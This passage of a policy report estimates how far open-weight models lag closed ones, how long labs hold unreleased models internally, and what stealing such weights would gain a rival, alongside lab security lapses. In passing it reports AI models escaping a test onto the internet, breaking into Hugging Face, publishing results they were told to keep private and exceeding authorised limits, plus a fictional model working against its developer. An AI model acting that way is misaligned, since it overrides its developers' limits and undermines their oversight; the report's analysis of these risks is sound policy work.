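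*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent estimate, from 3 December. It uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on a common scale. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

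Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but a lag measured this way grows daily until the next open release. One release can also catch up with several closed models at once. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook Fable 5 and matched Fable 5.1 on the day it came out. By Raschka's day counts, Fable 5 had stayed ahead for up to 148 days and Fable 5.1 for 64.

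### The open lag in hacking

In July 2026, UK AISI published the most detailed comparison of open and closed models' hacking abilities. It tested two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a website or working out how a program functions without its source code. The easiest tasks suited a technically minded beginner and the hardest an expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it, and V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

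UK AISI also ran both models through a simulated 32-step break-in that would take a human expert about 20 hours, the same one Kimi K3 later attempted. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier in hacking. The headline range of four to seven months therefore applies to GLM-5.2, the better of the two open models, while V4-Pro was further behind on long attacks.

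The lower figure comes from the larger test, but only eight of its 70 tasks were at expert level, so it measures the most dangerous skills least well. The higher figure comes from a few simulated networks, and AISI treats it as weaker evidence. A model may also stall in a long attack because it plans badly, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. They were also cheap to run. At list prices, one attempt at a simulated break-in cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus.

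AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched only closed models from before that jump. If the usual lag of four to seven months had held, an open model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026.

The evidence since July doesn't settle whether one did. Kimi K3 improved on GLM-5.2, scoring 32% against 24% on the Chrome exploit tasks and getting six steps further into the break-in on average, but CAISI placed it well below the leading American models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, on a version of Epoch's index for hacking. Counting back from October gives a date between mid-March and mid-April, a range that includes Anthropic's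 announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in late summer gives a date before that announcement.

| Estimate | Open model or period | Open lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, open model plausibly as good | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, open model scores higher | January to May 2026 | 6 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
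| UK AISI, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December | 3 months |
| Raschka, general ability | Amazon Ergo, on 3 December | 6 months |

These estimates are compatible because they use different tests and different rules for what counts as a match. The best open models seem to be two to five months behind in general ability when they come out, and four to seven months behind in hacking. A model that is half a year behind can still do harm. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 built working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

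### The internal lead, model by model

The table lists models for which there is some public evidence of when internal use began. The last column shows who supplied the dates.

| Model | Earliest known internal use | What happened next | Internal lead | Who supplied the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About six months before launch | Released March 2023 | About 6 months | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 | At least three weeks before launch | Released 7 August 2025 | At least 3 weeks | OpenAI |
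| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | Announced for partners on 7 April; Fable 5 on general sale 9 June | About 3.5 months, up to Fable 5 | Anthropic for February and April; Raschka's day counts for June |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | By about mid-May 2026 | Withdrawn, then back in internal use; unreleased in late July | At least 10 weeks | OpenAI's disclosures, with Transformer's estimate of the delay |
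| OpenAI's stronger pre-release test model | By July 2026 | Unreleased at the time | Unknown | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By late September 2026 | October release shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra on sale by late November | About 2 months or more, up to GPT-6.2 | Press reports |

The date for Mythos Preview is the most reliable of those for 2026, because Anthropic gave it in its published report on the model's safety tests. Some outsiders had access before the announcement. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that a misconfigured website exposed draft announcements in late March, and that Anthropic then confirmed it was already testing the model with selected customers. Anthropic's staff therefore had the model to themselves for about a month at most, much less than the three and a half months before the public could buy a model of its class.

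OpenAI's mathematics model is harder to date. It made headlines in May for its mathematical ability, but OpenAI disclosed only in July that the model had broken out onto the internet and posted benchmark results it had been told to keep private. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* estimates that at least ten weeks passed between the incident and the disclosure. OpenAI may have been using the model for some time before the incident, so ten weeks is a minimum. The stronger model in the next row took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is not publicly known when OpenAI began using that model or whether it later went on sale under another name.

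Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. By late November, customers could use GPT-6.2 Astra for $20 a month, according to OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. If GPT-6.2 is at least as capable as GPT-6.1, shelving GPT-6.1 delayed public access to its level of ability by only a month or two.

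The America First Policy Institute estimated that in-house models were about two months ahead in early 2026, which is within this range. But the table contains only models that became known through a release, a leak or an incident, so it would not include a model that a developer had quietly used for a year.

### Adding the two intervals for Mythos

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview 105 days, or about 3.5 months, before Fable 5 went on general sale. Adding AISI's figure of four to seven months for how far open models lag gives 7.5 to 10.5 months. On this estimate, someone who stole Mythos Preview on its first day of internal use would have had a model ahead of every open-weight model for that long.

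For general ability, the gap can be calculated from actual dates instead of the average. Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken Fable 5 by 4 November, 253 days after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. That is a little over eight months, well inside the range.

The sum is an illustration, partly because it treats Fable 5 and Mythos as the same model. AISI's lag is for hacking, and Fable 5 is weaker at hacking than Mythos, so its launch did not put Mythos's hacking ability on sale. The version that staff used in February was also an early one, and may have been less capable than the model that partners received in April. If so, an open model could have matched it sooner.

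Other developers' releases also affect how long a lead lasts. GPT-5.5 went on sale on 23 April, 58 days after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview, and AISI counts both among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. If GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, the public had a model of that ability well before June, though with safeguards that a stolen copy of Mythos might have lacked.

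| What ends the internal lead | Internal lead | Open lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 on sale, with AISI's lag | 3.5 months | 4 to 7 months | 7.5 to 10.5 months |
| Fable 5 on sale, general ability only | 3.5 months | Up to 4.9 months | Up to 8.3 months |
| GPT-5.5 on sale, with AISI's lag | 1.9 months | 4 to 7 months | About 6 to 9 months |
| Mythos's full hacking ability on general sale | No planned end | Not yet begun | Unknown |

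The totals measure the lead over models that anyone can download, but a rival developer with unreleased models of its own may be closer behind. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so it had the finished model at least several days, and probably longer, before anyone could download it.

### Whether a longer internal lead makes the total longer

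The same sum works for forecasts only if open developers need the closed model's release in order to catch up. In that case, if Anthropic had held Fable 5 back for another three months, the total would have grown by three months.

Suppose Fable 5 had launched three months later. If Moonshot makes progress entirely by itself, it would still have published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The internal lead would have grown by three months and the open lag would have shrunk from almost five months to less than two, so the total would have stayed at eight months. If Moonshot can start copying Fable 5's abilities only when it can query the model, the match would also have come three months later, in early February 2027, and the total would have been more than eleven months.

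The truth is probably somewhere in between. Open developers do their own research, but they also learn what is possible from closed releases and can train on those models' answers. The more they rely on those answers, the more a longer internal lead widens the total gap between unreleased and open models.

### What the distillation campaigns show

American agencies believe that some Chinese companies rely heavily on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In a September 2026 advisory, summarised by eSecurity Planet, they accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. If the accusation is correct, these companies thought the answers were worth considerable effort and some risk, and distillation probably helps explain why open models are so close behind.

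The advisory doesn't show how much of the companies' progress came from distillation. Even with billions of tokens, the count isn't enough to determine how much a model learned from them, or how much later the model would have appeared without them. Tom's Hardware reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. The campaigns also aren't evidence about weight theft, because the companies could send these requests without access to the model files.

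Raschka's figures give some indirect evidence on both sides. The best Chinese open model in December was about three months ahead of Amazon's Ergo, the best American one. We would expect such a gap if Chinese developers had a shortcut that Amazon didn't use, but Moonshot may simply be better at building models. But Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024. The advisory doesn't name Meta, which had plenty of chips of its own, so a developer can apparently keep the lag short without covert distillation.

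The defences that closed developers have since put up may provide a better test. Anthropic described stronger protection against distillation in October 2026, and developers increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training a copy. If distillation has been the main reason for the short lag, the lag should now grow. On the index that Raschka uses, it had not grown by 4 November. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3 in July. But Moonshot had probably collected most of its training data before the new defences were in place, so models released in 2027 will be more informative.

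Even with those models, the answer may be unclear because the supply of chips is also changing. The US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai has delayed its releases because it can get fewer advanced chips. The article suggests that the lag of Chinese models, which Mozilla put at three to six months in September, could grow to as much as nine. If it does, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was better protection against distillation or a shortage of chips.

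### What could change the internal lead

Caution tends to lengthen the lead that internal models have. Leaked drafts show that Anthropic was already planning a slow release for Mythos because of its hacking ability. A model's misbehaviour can have the same effect, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra and OpenAI's mathematics model.

A safety delay holds back the developer but not a thief. OpenAI withdrew the mathematics model from internal use until it had better safeguards, which one employee described as coming "at expense to internal acceleration". A thief with a copy could have kept using the model during that time while OpenAI did not. Such a pause also lengthens the period in which a stolen copy is ahead of public models.

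Cost can also delay a release. The drafts called Mythos "very expensive for us to serve", and Anthropic wanted to make it much more efficient before a general release. A company can afford to run such a model for its own researchers long before it can offer it to millions of customers. A thief could too, since they would pay at least as much to run the model but would have far fewer users.

Competition shortens the internal lead. On 27 March, The Decoder reported that OpenAI's next model, codenamed Spud, had finished pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 less than four weeks later. If GPT-5.5 was Spud, OpenAI did the remaining training and testing in little more than a month. The Decoder also expected both companies to time the release of their best models to suit their planned stock market listings, which would give them a reason to release a model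 unrelated to whether it is ready.

Delaney and colleagues expect developers to grow reluctant to sell models that speed up AI research, and competition has less effect on those models. The internal lead could therefore grow for research models while it shrinks for commercial products, which account for almost all of the public dates.

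## How much a stolen internal model would speed up a rival

A thief who holds an unreleased model months before anyone can download an equal still has to turn those months into progress. How much progress depends on the model's research multiplier, the number of times faster AI research goes with its help than with no AI help at all. A rival that steals a model works at a higher multiplier until an equal becomes free to download, so a simple formula illustrates the gain:

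months of research gained = (m1 − m0) × T

Here m1 is the rival's research speed multiplier with the stolen model, m0 is its multiplier with the best model it can already use, and T is the number of months until an equally capable model is openly available. The table assumes that T is 6 months and m0 is 1.2, which means the rival's existing models already make its research 20% faster.

| Multiplier with the stolen model (m1) | Research gained | Research gained if scarce chips halve the benefit |
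|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.6 months | 0.3 months |
| 1.5 | 1.8 months | 0.9 months |
| 3 | 10.8 months | 5.4 months |

These are months of research at the speed of people working without AI. A rival that already works 1.2 times as fast would save only a month and a half, because that is how long it would take to do 1.8 months' worth.

If the rival's own unreleased models gave it a multiplier of 1.4, a stolen model with a multiplier of 1.5 would gain it 0.6 months instead of 1.8. If the rival's other options improved so that m0 rose steadily from 1.2 to 1.5 over the six months, the gain would fall from 1.8 months to 0.9. A longer T increases the gain. With the 7.5 to 10.5 months estimated for Mythos Preview, a fixed m0 of 1.2 and an m1 of 1.5, the rival would gain about 2.3 to 3.2 months.

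The formula leaves out the rival's other uses of the model, such as selling access to it or using it in military operations. It also assumes a single theft. A rival that stole each new model when its developer started using it would never have to go back to m0.

The formula also ignores compounding. Faster research produces a better model sooner, which speeds up the next round of research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this with a number similar to the reproduction number of a disease. Each improvement has a larger effect in the next development cycle if the number is above 1, and the effect fades if it is below 1, because research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it. If a theft gains a rival 1.8 months in the first cycle and each later cycle adds half as much as the one before, the total approaches 3.6 months. If each cycle added more than the one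 before, the total would have no such limit.

### What developers report about their own research

Developers have published most of the evidence on how much their models help. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4 the AI "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. It had not reached AL5 in any area.

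Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. Even if the ratings are right, the index measures a share of the work, not how much faster research goes. If the 26% took no staff time and everything else went at its old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be higher, because AI also helps with most of the rest, or lower, because supervising Claude takes time and some of the 26% may be work that nobody would have done without it.

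Anthropic also reported in September that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. The two findings are compatible, because speeding up one part of a job doesn't shorten the other parts. If coding takes half the time of a research project and AI makes coding eight times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at the company.

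The same month, OpenAI claimed to have built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports the claim with measurements of how the company's staff use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code for hours at a time. By mid-August these agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. An AI classifier judged whether they had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the cases where the outcome was unclear.

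The intern still needed a lot of supervision. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures, because researchers will spend more of their time on the work that is hardest to automate and because computing power limits how much they can do.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models got better, so the figures don't measure the models alone.

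One figure in the November report is closer to a multiplier. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output were proportional to its headcount, the first answer would mean that the agents made the remaining 60% of staff about 1.7 times as productive. The same calculation for computing power gives about 1.4. Both figures are probably too high, since a team that loses 40% of its people but keeps all its chips should lose less than 40% of its output. They are also based on the opinions of only 101 people, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the report.

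### Independent tests of AI researchers

AI has looked less capable in outside tests, partly because it has to work alone in them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that data in tables has changed in a way that makes a model's predictions unreliable. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of credits for using the model and separate funds for chips. The researchers who had written the two papers then graded the results as if they were reviewing for the conference.

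The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. This surprised the twelve collaborators who had made predictions beforehand, most of whom expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents mostly failed because of poor judgement. They began with sensible ideas close to the authors' own, then dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Other AI systems reviewed the work and found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both agents used less than half their credits.

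Two papers are a very small sample. The graders had also already answered the same questions their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the work. In a run on one of the questions, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, so the result probably doesn't depend on the choice of Claude. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. If most of it is improving a score that a computer can check, the agents' weakness matters less.

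In October, Epoch AI tried a task of that kind by asking recent frontier models to invent a training method as good as one from a paper they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human-designed method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models' best attempt achieved 15% of that method's improvement, after experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. This early result covers only one method, but it suggests that the models had trouble finding new ideas even with a clear target.

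Neither test measures how much a stolen model would help a rival with good researchers, who could choose the questions, notice dead ends and leave the engineering to the AI. The tests are better evidence about a thief without such staff, for whom the model would do the engineering very well but direct the research poorly. Both tests used models available in the summer and early autumn of 2026, and an unreleased model might do better.

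### Whether AI progress has sped up

Another way to estimate the multiplier is to check whether models are improving faster than they used to. METR investigated this at Anthropic in autumn 2026, with deep access to the company. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes the findings at length and considers them grim but unsurprising.

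If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for at least half of the increase, AI's contribution alone would make progress at least 1.5 times as fast. The same calculation gives 1.15 at the low end of METR's range and 2 at the high end. The multiplier compared with no AI help would be somewhat higher, because researchers already had some help in the earlier period. This suggests a larger speed-up than Anthropic's September finding did. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

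The acceleration is easier to see in models the public can't use. According to thezvi, adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion, so outsiders can't check it.

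OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change. On its internal version of Epoch's Capabilities Index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% more than Epoch's figure of 14 since late 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic may be progressing at different speeds, but their measurements also cover different models and periods, so they don't show that Anthropic gets more help from AI.

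The most careful attempt to connect better models with faster research comes from a group led by Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. In their model this happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

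(return to research) × (extra research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability from better algorithms) > 1

They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled. They estimate the last number at 6.5, because Epoch's index rises by about 6.5 points whenever computing power times algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7. The middle number therefore has to be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

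The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, which would put the true gain further below the threshold. But they also think the gain per point is rising, so an average over the whole period may understate what the newest models add.

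The inputs to this calculation are rough. The estimate that algorithms triple in efficiency each year dates from 2024, and no developer has published how it divides its research spending among people, experiments and AI agents. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort has grown much faster than the rate used in the calculation, the threshold would be higher than 15%, unless algorithms have also improved faster.

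### Estimates for a theft in late 2026

A rival can gain from a stolen model even if AI progress isn't accelerating by itself, and the same data give a rough idea of how much. Epoch found that open models were 8 points behind closed ones on average. An internal lead of two months would add about 2 more, so a stolen model might be 10 points ahead of anything the rival can download. The table shows the effect of a 10-point lead under three estimates of how much productivity has risen over 16 points. It keeps the earlier assumptions that m0 is 1.2 and T is 6 months.

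| Estimated productivity gain over 16 points | Who made the estimate | Multiplier with the stolen model | Research gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | Low end of METR's survey of technical workers | 1.5 | 1.7 months |
| 2 times | High end of the same survey | 1.9 | 3.9 months |
| 4 times | Anthropic's staff | 2.9 | 9.9 months |

All three estimates come from people judging their own productivity, and being more productive at technical work is not the same as making faster research progress. The estimate in the last row is therefore probably much too high. The one in the first row is close to both the 1.5 calculated from METR's findings at Anthropic and Greenblatt's 2025 guess for a model that could automate junior research work. A single theft in late 2026 would plausibly gain a well-equipped rival about two to four months of research, or about half that if the rival was short of chips.

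This is less than the "long-term technological parity" that Covino and Delaney fear, but much more than the sceptics' simple comparison with open models implies. It also applies only to one moment. If each point of capability adds more to research than the last, the same 10-point gap will add more in 2027.

### What a thief would still lack

The estimates assume that the rival has enough computing power to use the stolen model as fully as its owner does. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August. OpenAI says that in October its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 each. At the median rate, a rival with 1,000 researchers would need about $300 million worth over six months of working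 days. Its real costs would be lower because it would not pay a seller's profit margin. But heavy users would push the total up, and a country under export controls may be unable to buy the chips at any reasonable price.

The rival would need other chips to test the agents' ideas, and if its stock of chips is fixed, each one that runs the stolen model leaves one fewer for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research computing for the final training of models and 90% for experiments and other training that did not go directly into a product. Estimates for Chinese developers are similar. The rival would skip the stolen model's final training run and the failed attempts that led to it, but would still have to run every experiment needed for the next model.

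Nobody knows how far better ideas can make up for fewer experiments. One study tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips, but the results were inconclusive. If ideas are a poor substitute for experiments, a rival whose agents propose ten times as many experiments gains little without the chips to run more of them. But if a good model can predict which experiments will fail, a rival short of chips might benefit more than the leader, because each failed experiment takes up a larger share of its chips.

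Improvements in algorithms may also be less useful to a rival with fewer chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that algorithms for the first stage of training improved by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but only about 1.5 times at small scale. Some of the methods that a stolen model helped to find might therefore be useful only in training runs too large for the rival to carry out. The rival might benefit more if it used the model to look for small-scale training methods, which the leading companies have had less reason to seek.

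A thief may also lack the software around the model. Agents need programs that share the work among thousands of copies, give each copy the right files and tools, and check the results. OpenAI's figures suggest that a stolen model would help least with the work a thief most needed done. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks in writing the code to run models efficiently for many users. They succeeded at 29% of tasks in building the environments where developers train and test models, according to the Russian account. An established developer such as DeepSeek already has software and engineers for this work, so it would lose less time than a spy agency starting from nothing.

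The stolen weights also don't include the model's training data. The thief could have the model write new training data, but data from experts or real users would be harder to replace. Cunningham and colleagues mention the view that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, from better filtering of web text to costly material for the later stages of training. If that is right, a rival with only the weights would have trouble building a better model.

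Staff may be the hardest part to steal. OpenAI's researchers said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people. Those working on the later stages of training and on safety credited people with all the main ideas, while one specialist in early training said an agent had suggested important ones. Another researcher thought he was still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last. A rival without researchers of this quality would have to rely on the agents' judgement, which fell short in the trial by Kirgis and colleagues.

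The leading Chinese developers already have good researchers and build strong models, so their main shortage is probably chips. For a state with a weak AI industry, the lack of experienced staff and working software might reduce the gain from a stolen model by much more than half.

These limits would matter less if a model could direct research as well as carry it out. A thief would then need fewer skilled people, and the model could write more of the missing software. The thief would still need chips, and might need more of them, because it could put many more copies of the model to useful work.

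### The theft in AI 2027

The best-known account of such a theft is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI might come to automate its own development. A made-up American company, OpenBrain, leads the field. In mid-2026 its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind, and China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI. Chinese spies consider stealing OpenBrain's current model, but worry that a theft would prompt the company to improve its security before it has a better model to steal.

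By early 2027 OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2, which triples the speed of its algorithmic progress. The company keeps the model for its own research, and China steals the weights in February. The American president responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because China has moved much of its computing power to a heavily protected site.

In the scenario, the theft helps China but doesn't put it ahead. OpenBrain has more chips and soon replaces Agent-2 with better models, while China has to do its research with fewer copies of an older one. By the autumn China has narrowed the gap by four months and is about two months behind. Only part of that gain comes from the theft, because China has also pooled its chips and researchers in one national project.

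In the illustrative formula, a multiplier of 3 gains a rival 10.8 months of research over six months, or 5.4 if scarce chips halve the benefit. This gain is relative to what the rival would have achieved without the theft. The scenario's smaller change is consistent with the formula because the leader is also speeding up, and the gap shrinks only if the rival moves faster than the leader. A rival could therefore gain months of research and still fall further behind.

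Kokotajlo and colleagues chose the multiplier, the date of the theft and its success, so the scenario is not evidence that a theft would work this way. thezvi considers METR's findings at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario's timeline, which supports its forecast of faster research but not its account of what a thief could do. The scenario is more useful for showing how a theft might affect the leader's decisions. When OpenBrain finds signs that its newest model is working against it, the company and the government have to decide whether to slow down, and one of the strongest arguments for carrying on is that China is only two months behind.

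## How unreleased models are protected now and what the rules require

Stealing an unreleased model can save a rival months of research. Developers publish little about how they guard their models, and outsiders can verify even less. Developers' own policies suggest that criminals would struggle to copy an unreleased model's weights, but that a state that made the theft a priority might well succeed.

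### Which attackers developers claim to stop

AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety practices, compared the security promises of three leading companies. The comparison appears to date from before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

| Developer | What it promised | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" | Left out state programmes aimed specifically at Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and insiders who could request access to systems that process weights |
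| Google DeepMind | Security from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on a model's abilities | Called these levels recommendations |
| OpenAI | A "High" standard now and a "Critical" one later | Named no attackers |

Anthropic was the most open about which attackers its protections did not cover. These included rival states that attack the company directly or recruit its staff, the attackers that people worried about a head start most want to stop. Google DeepMind recommended about SL4 for models that have nearly replaced people in AI research. OpenAI's standard was so general that AI Lab Watch could only guess that it was equivalent to SL2 or slightly better.

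*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Bearman, 2026) puts the protection of the most advanced internal models higher, at roughly SL3. Theo Bearman, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also wrote *Closing the AI Security Gap* and helped write the report by Delaney and colleagues, so these three sources are not independent. Both estimates are outsiders' judgements. AI Lab Watch thinks a company could not simply prove its security level to others even if it wanted to.

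Anthropic described its protections in more detail in a February 2026 risk report, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* highlights two of them. One, which RAND lists under SL4, allows computers to run only approved programs. The other limits how fast data can leave the company, but Anthropic enforces this limit in its network, while SL4 calls for a limit in hardware. These two measures bring Anthropic closer to SL4 but are not enough to reach it, because a company needs all of a level's protections to stop the attackers that level is meant to stop.

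### Anthropic's lapses in spring 2026

Anthropic had three security lapses in March and April 2026. They came from much simpler failures than the ones SL4 is meant to prevent, and none was a reported theft of model weights.

In March the company misconfigured its website and exposed the draft announcements of Mythos. Later that month it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, the program customers use to have Claude work on software. That code is an example of the software that a thief with only the weights would lack, though it does not contain a model.

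The third lapse let outsiders use a restricted model. ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, describes a group on the chat service Discord that hunts for information about unreleased models. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, members used a contractor's access and common internet search tools to reach it. They guessed the model's online location from information exposed in an earlier data breach at another company, Mercor. Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration. The group reportedly also had access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

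Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the intrusion went beyond the contractor's environment or affected its own systems. That was an early statement, but it fits the account of how the group got in.

Better control of contractors' accounts and more careful checks before publishing might have prevented all three lapses, which supports Karnofsky's view that companies neglect routine security. Limits on outgoing data would not have prevented any of them. In the Mythos case, the group avoided hacking tasks so that Anthropic would be less likely to notice it, and a spy who wanted help with AI research could have been just as discreet.

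In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The stolen information was algorithmic insights or something close to them, so protecting the model weights would not have prevented the theft.

### OpenAI's pause on Astra

OpenAI tightened its security in the summer of 2026 because it was worried about what its models might do. In July, its agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The company then stopped running frontier models on its research computers if the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It let each project restart only after a review. In early August, its staff told a security conference that they were slowing testing while they improved security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber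 capabilities* (2026).

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had "Critical" hacking ability, the highest category in its safety policy. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet a new set of security requirements, which included isolated test environments, tighter limits on networks and tools, more monitoring, and stronger protection and encryption of the weights. Chief executive Sam Altman said the company still meant to release the model widely but needed a little longer to do so safely (Fiegerman, *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards over cyber risks*, 2026).

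OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of how much time and computing power these protections take. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, on the latest models it meant to release. By 18 August some work on Astra met the new requirements, but a significant number of projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

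OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It listed malicious users and harmful actions by the model itself as the dangers these safeguards had to cover, but did not list theft of the weights.

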